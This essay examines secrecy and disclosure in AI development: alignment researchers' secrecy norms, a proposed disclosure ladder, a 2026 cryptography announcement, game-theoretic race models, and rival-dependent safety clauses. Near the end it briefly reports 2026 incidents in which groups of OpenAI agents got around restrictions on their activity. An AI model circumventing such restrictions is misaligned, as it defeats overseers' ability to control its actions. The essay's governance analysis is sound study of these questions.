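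When somebody proposes secrecy, Bostrom advises remembering that such policies have often served special interests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote that in the culture of secrecy, "access to deeper secrets conveys higher status", and that people whose power comes from secrets will naturally see publication as a threat to the nation. Kantrowitz argued that a country would do better with openness, at least in peacetime, even if it cared only about military strength.

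Complaints from inside AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, fit his description. By 2023 some alignment researchers had strict norms against sharing ideas that might speed up AI development. Researchers who called an idea too dangerous to share looked clever and responsible, and nobody else could examine the idea to show they were wrong. Some of these secrets turned out to be techniques published years earlier, with mixed results. The researchers had not checked because a long literature search seemed pointless for an idea they did not plan to pursue. Within organisations, access to secrets became a sign of status, and leaders could defend a decision by saying they had reasons they could not share.

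Letting a small trusted circle review the secrets would not solve this. The circle would soon have too many to review, and the next important idea might come from someone outside it. A stricter test would withhold an idea only if there is strong evidence that it works at scale, advances AI substantially, is not already known and has no particular benefit for safety. The complaints are based on personal experience and include no count of cases, so they don't show how common the trouble was. Still, they support Bostrom's assumption better than computer security does. Exceptions spread among alignment researchers because people could claim one without penalty and nobody could check the claim.

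### A disclosure ladder

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes rules about evidence that would make claims about AI safety checkable. The rules start from a presumption of openness and include a "disclosure ladder" with four levels. At the first, researchers publish everything they legally can. At the second, they publish but remove the dangerous parts, such as the details of an attack. At the third, they share sensitive material only with vetted outsiders who try to replicate or break the result. At the fourth, they announce immediately that they are withholding something and why, then release it when the risk has fallen or someone has found a remedy.

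A committee with at least one independent safety reviewer would have to approve each restriction. Its members would record who might misuse the material and how, how much harm would follow, whether a milder restriction would be enough, which level of restriction they had chosen, and when they would review the decision. They would sign a public log entry with their names, the kinds of material withheld and the review date. Anyone could challenge the decision before a second committee, at least half of whose members would have to be new.

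These rules provide many of the limits placed on coordinated disclosure, and the log would also let other laboratories see restraint. But researchers would learn from it how often their colleagues withhold work, and if that were more often than they had thought, some might feel less obliged to share. Navaie also holds that announcing a restriction does not defeat it. Bostrom is less sure, because an adversary who learns that someone is concealing an idea may infer that it is worth finding. He gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after the government tried to ban it.

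Laboratories also have little reason to be the first to adopt the rules. Navaie describes adoption as a coordination problem, because a laboratory that accepts the paperwork and hostile checking falls behind competitors that don't. He suggests that conferences make the rules a condition of acceptance, that funders reserve 5 to 10 per cent of their safety budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims, and that regulators and public buyers ask for compliance. So far he has shown only that people can apply his scoring system to published papers. No one has tested whether it improves research or changes what researchers expect of one another.

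### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 the rival AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they named no algorithms and said that they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They added that the public was in no immediate danger and that the newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers, did not share the weaknesses.

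Rumours about encryption discoveries had been circulating for at least a week. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported on 29 November that researchers had set up the Cryptography Incident Review Group, whose 21 members advise on how to disclose a cryptographic break and whom to tell. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the lack of detail had led people to fear that banks and the internet would break. The statement was partly an attempt to correct this by giving more information, which is one of the responses Bostrom lists.

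Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, criticises the secrecy. He understands that the experts who know the details have sworn secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak. Others had to work from clues. One cryptographic engineer studied which algorithms the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, had flagged in its advice, and inferred that the discovery might be an attack on a widely used family of codes. If he was right, the official warning revealed part of the secret. Soghoian contrasts this with research that Anthropic had published on 30 November on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers could read it and soon judged it interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. The comparison is not quite fair, because a weakness in systems that people already rely on is more dangerous to publish.

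The two companies followed only the first half of coordinated disclosure. They warned an authority, pointed the public to a remedy and promised to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027. They did not set a date for publishing the methods or name an outside reviewer who could dispute the need for silence. A researcher who finds the next weakness therefore knows to tell the government, but does not know when or whether she may tell her colleagues.

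She may also expect that she will have to stop work. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (published in The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*). The agency was also considering security clearances for such work and being the first to see any significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. If researchers believe that reporting a discovery will end their project, some will report late, and others may publish before anyone can ask them not to.

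In their joint statement, two competitors publicly declared that they were holding back, which supports restraint by giving each better grounds to expect the same from the other next time. But they also pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The three American companies may keep to a pause as long as each expects the others to, but they have little reason to expect a pause from a laboratory that the NSA cannot ask for one.

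## What AI developers reveal about one another

An AI developer's beliefs about its rivals partly determine whether it keeps to a pause or spends another month testing a model before release. News about a rival's capabilities, or about how carefully the rival behaves, can change those beliefs. The dangers of news about capabilities are easiest to see in a mathematical model.

### A race in which knowledge adds to the danger

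*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

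The danger depends on three numbers. The first is the number of teams, *n*. The second is the maximum capability, µ, with each team's capability equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. Dropping every precaution adds only one point to a team's score, so when µ is high, capability matters much more than dropping precautions. The third is enmity, *e*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

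Armstrong and colleagues worked out the equilibrium for three states of knowledge. In the table, *x* is the winner's capability, Δ is the gap between the two most capable teams, and *K* is *en* − *e* + 1. Safety levels cannot exceed 1, even where the formula gives a higher value.

| What teams know | Winner's safety level | Risk of disaster | *n* = 2, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | *n* = 2, *e* = 1/2, µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
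| No capabilities, not even their own | µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(*en*) if µ < *en*; otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only their own | *x*/*K* | 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)*K*) if µ < *K*; otherwise *K*^*n*/((*n* + 1)µ^*n*) | 1/3 | 5/9 |
| Everyone's | Δ/*e* | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if µ < *e*; otherwise add (µ − *e*)^(*n* + 1)/(*e*(*n* + 1)µ^*n*) to this | 5/12 | 5/12 |

Suppose two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) have capabilities between 0 and 2. If neither knows anything about capabilities, each expects to win half the time. A team that lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.99 raises its chance of winning by 0.005. But it also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. These effects cancel out, so both teams choose complete safety.

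Now suppose that each team learns its own capability but not its rival's. Each then sets its safety level at half its capability, because the less capable a team is, the more risk it must take to have a chance of winning. The more capable team still wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 1/3.

If all capabilities are public, the risk of disaster depends only on the gap between the two teams. The leader has to cut its precautions until the other team could not overtake it even by dropping all of its own. A leader that is ahead by 0.2 therefore runs an 80 per cent risk of disaster, while one that is ahead by 1 or more runs none. Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk is 5/12, or about 42 per cent.

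Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard but don't assign it to one of Bostrom's subtypes. It fits unveiling hazard best, because the teams' caution depends on shared ignorance. However, four-fifths of the increase from 0 to 5/12 (the step from 0 to 1/3) comes from teams learning their own capabilities, which secrecy between companies cannot prevent. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues could argue that AI researchers were ignorant of their own capabilities, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies that test every new model now know much more about themselves, so the relevant comparison for them is between 1/3 and 5/12.

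Even that comparison can reverse, as the last column shows. With milder enmity and a narrower range of capabilities, the risk is 5/9 when teams know only their own capability and 5/12 when everything is public. All the teams in this race are fairly weak, and a weak team that cannot see its rival's capability cuts corners as a precaution against losing. When capabilities are public, a team with a clear lead can stop cutting corners.

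### When disclosure calms a race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed the assumption that the highest score always wins. In real research a weaker team sometimes gets lucky. In their model of two competing states with scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)).

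The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. At *m* = 0, each state has an even chance of winning, and as *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives it 95 per cent.

Publishing capabilities has two opposite effects in this model. States that find they are far apart compete less, because the one behind has little hope of catching up and the one ahead can take precautions with little risk of losing. States that find they are close together cut their precautions drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot a case with enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, where public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when *m* is above 6. The original warning against publicity is therefore wrong when luck matters enough, and also in a fully decisive race if enmity and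 µ are both low. After the correction, teams that know nothing are still always at least as safe as teams that know only their own capability.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. President Eisenhower had treated the American satellite programme as a low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The launch showed that the Soviet programme was further along than he had thought, and the United States put up its own satellite four months later. The Soviet Union also boasted of a missile force it did not have, and the US Air Force privately expected it to have hundreds of missiles by 1959. In 1961 the Americans, who had built 40, learned that the Soviet Union had four. The American force still grew to more than a thousand by 1965, although the model predicts that finding out they were far ahead would have calmed the Americans.

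It is hard to say how decisive the race in AI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive (a high *m*) when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one, which describes much of the recent progress in language models. But customers can switch to a better model later, so being first may do little to decide the race.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, examines a more drastic kind of openness, in which laboratories publish all their capability findings at once. In his baseline, three laboratories race from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each has reason to hurry, because arriving early improves its odds of winning a commercial prize and because it counts only a third of the danger its speed creates. It will accept another month of delay only if that lowers the cumulative hazard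 (the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole period) by at least 0.083. If the three chose a common pace, they would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.0025.

Full publication removes both reasons to hurry. No laboratory can get ahead, because the others immediately learn whatever it discovers. Each laboratory's research also moves all three forward, so each has to consider all the danger that its research adds. In the model, they slow down to the pace they would have chosen if they had decided together. The period lasts 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 6 per cent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from an illustrative scenario, so only the direction of the change deserves much weight.

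This result is compatible with the 2013 model because the two concern different information. A laboratory that learns its rival is slightly ahead has a reason to cut corners. If it also learns the rival's method, it has caught up. Developers usually publish their test scores and keep their training methods secret, which is closer to the dangerous case than to Gan's. He adds that real publication would fall short of his ideal, since releases come late, laboratories keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. People who want to misuse the findings can read them too.

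### Unsafe choices and talk of a race

Rivals also learn about one another's conduct. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a participant forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved him one and a half. The unsafe choice also gave a larger immediate payoff, but it increased his own risk of a setback if he won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a one in five chance of being the last.

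The main analysis covered 338 participants. After an opponent made an unsafe choice, the odds that a participant would make one in the next round were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high as after a safe choice. This resembles the conditional compliance of the tram passengers. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker, because being ahead significantly reduced unsafe choices in one version of the full analysis but not in the other.

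All of these findings came from exploratory analysis, which the researchers did after the hypotheses they had registered in advance failed. They had expected people to choose more safely when the maximum risk of a setback was 90 per cent instead of 60, and expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. Every participant could see what the opponent had done, so the experiment doesn't show whether hiding unsafe choices would have made people safer. A setback hurt only the person who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

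Talk of a race may have a similar effect even when nobody has seen a rival cut corners. Fernández Domingos and Han cite work, including a 2018 paper by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, arguing that race rhetoric and strategic competition may undermine cooperation on responsible AI. A government that believes it is in a race expects its rival to skimp on safety. It starts to see its own caution as a handicap, and when it speeds up, it gives its rival evidence that the race is real.

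Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) give examples of such language in *Against racing to AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking.) In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the American government's 2025 plan for AI had "Winning the Race" in its title. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum denied that a race to AGI was under way when they wrote. They argue that racing may make sense for a country whose opponent is certain to race, but that a country's decision to race makes its opponent more likely to race too.

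If they were right, the claim that countries were racing was false but could become true because people believed it. The tram company's figure, by contrast, was true and became false. A false claim about a race is not a norm hazard, because norm hazards involve true information. But a true report that powerful officials believe in the race can change a rival's expectations just as much.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support. Such statements give each company some reason to expect restraint from the others, but they are easy to make. Later that month six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. Gan points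 out that the accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed, and in his model it does not slow the race.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

The leading developers have written something like conditional compliance into their safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards that dangerous models require. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The clause may not last, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the whole framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging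 Face*, 2026).

Google made a broader reservation in February 2025, when it wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The overview of the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), no longer includes this statement, but rivals still affect how the company judges risk. When it assesses whether people could misuse a model, it considers what other public models can do. It reasons that if they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own model probably adds little risk. It may also accept its security against theft as adequate if this matches the security of comparable models.

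Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. The company does not promise to follow the recommendations alone, but it has made commitments aimed at following them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. Until February 2026, it had promised to stop training a sufficiently dangerous model unless it could be sure of safety. It dropped this promise partly because of its rivals' conduct. Semafor reported that one executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

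Suppose another developer releases a model that can help people make biological weapons, with almost no safeguards, and the news gets out. Google could conclude that its model adds less risk than it had thought. OpenAI could relax its requirements after completing its checks. Anthropic would keep to its plans but lose the confidence it needs to follow the stricter recommendations. Each company would be responding to a true report about a rival, and each response would become news for the other two. None of the three calls this a norm hazard, but it is one if they end up with weaker safeguards than they would all have preferred.

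OpenAI's conditions would slow such a slide. Because the company must confirm the facts, a rumour should not be enough, and its promise to stay more protective should keep its safeguards from falling as low as the offender's. The frameworks can also lead a developer to act on good news about its rivals. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that Anthropic has promised to match rivals' safeguards if they are more effective and it can adopt them at similar cost.

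These clauses also have a reasonable basis. If anyone can get the same dangerous help from an unguarded model, strict safeguards on another model prevent less harm. This reasoning does not apply to models that might do damage on their own initiative, because each additional one adds danger. Google's framework is consistent with this distinction. For models that could automate AI research, it does not list other developers' safeguards among its deployment considerations, although it still compares developers' security against theft.

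### Hidden lapses

News of a lapse can weaken everyone's safeguards, but hiding lapses can weaken them too. The prospect of a rival's response is one reason to behave well, and a rival cannot respond to a lapse it doesn't know about. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that try to keep their AI capabilities in step with progress in safety. Each knows that if it starts racing, the other will too. But a firm can develop a model internally for some time before deploying it, and its rival sees only deployed models. The longer this delay, the bigger the lead a cheating firm can build before the other reacts.

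When the risk of disaster is low, the firms race no matter how quickly they would discover cheating. When the risk is high enough, restraint can last no matter how long discovery takes. Between these levels, provided the risk is also below a ceiling, restraint lasts only if cheating would be discovered soon enough. The prospect of discovery therefore helps keep the firms cooperating, even though an actual discovery would end their cooperation. An industry that concealed lapses to protect its safety norms would make those norms easier to break.

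Secrecy can also weaken a norm inside the company that is hiding the lapse. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how organisations come to accept breaches of their own rules when nothing terrible follows. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers had repeatedly found damage to the seals on its booster rockets. Each safe flight made the damage look more acceptable, until those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was dangerous. Popitz feared the effect of exposing violations, but NASA insiders got used to violations that outsiders hardly knew about. Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and acknowledge that the cases don't show how often such drift ends in disaster.

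Some have recommended that AI developers report safety findings to outsiders, and that the industry set up anonymous, no-fault incident reporting like that in American aviation. Anonymous reporting would let developers learn from a failure without knowing whose it was, which might make it harder for them to excuse their own lapses by pointing to a particular rival's. But anonymity also protects the offender from penalties, and with so few leading developers, the others might easily guess who it was. Anonymous reports are better suited to honest mistakes than to broken promises, because rivals need to know who broke a promise.

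What the public learns currently depends heavily on the developer. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a new model had critical capabilities for cyberattacks. It made the announcement within a day of reaching this conclusion, and said it wanted to be transparent with the public and with security experts. Its rivals learned about the model's capabilities at the same time as the public.

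Information came out less directly about two incidents that year in which groups of OpenAI's agents got around restrictions on their activity. In *The Crowd in the Machine*, Simon (2026) had to piece the events together from outside investigations, OpenAI's own reports and the press, without the agents' full transcripts. The investigators of the larger incident warned that their automated analysis might overstate how closely the agents had coordinated. Rivals without access to the transcripts had to judge OpenAI's conduct from the same selected material.

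Without a common standard for reporting incidents, a developer that reports its failures can look more careless than one that hides them, which can mislead rivals about which one is keeping to the norm. An agreed standard would specify which incidents a developer must report, how soon, to whom and with what records. It could also require the developer to report what it changed afterwards, so that rivals would learn about the correction as well as the lapse.
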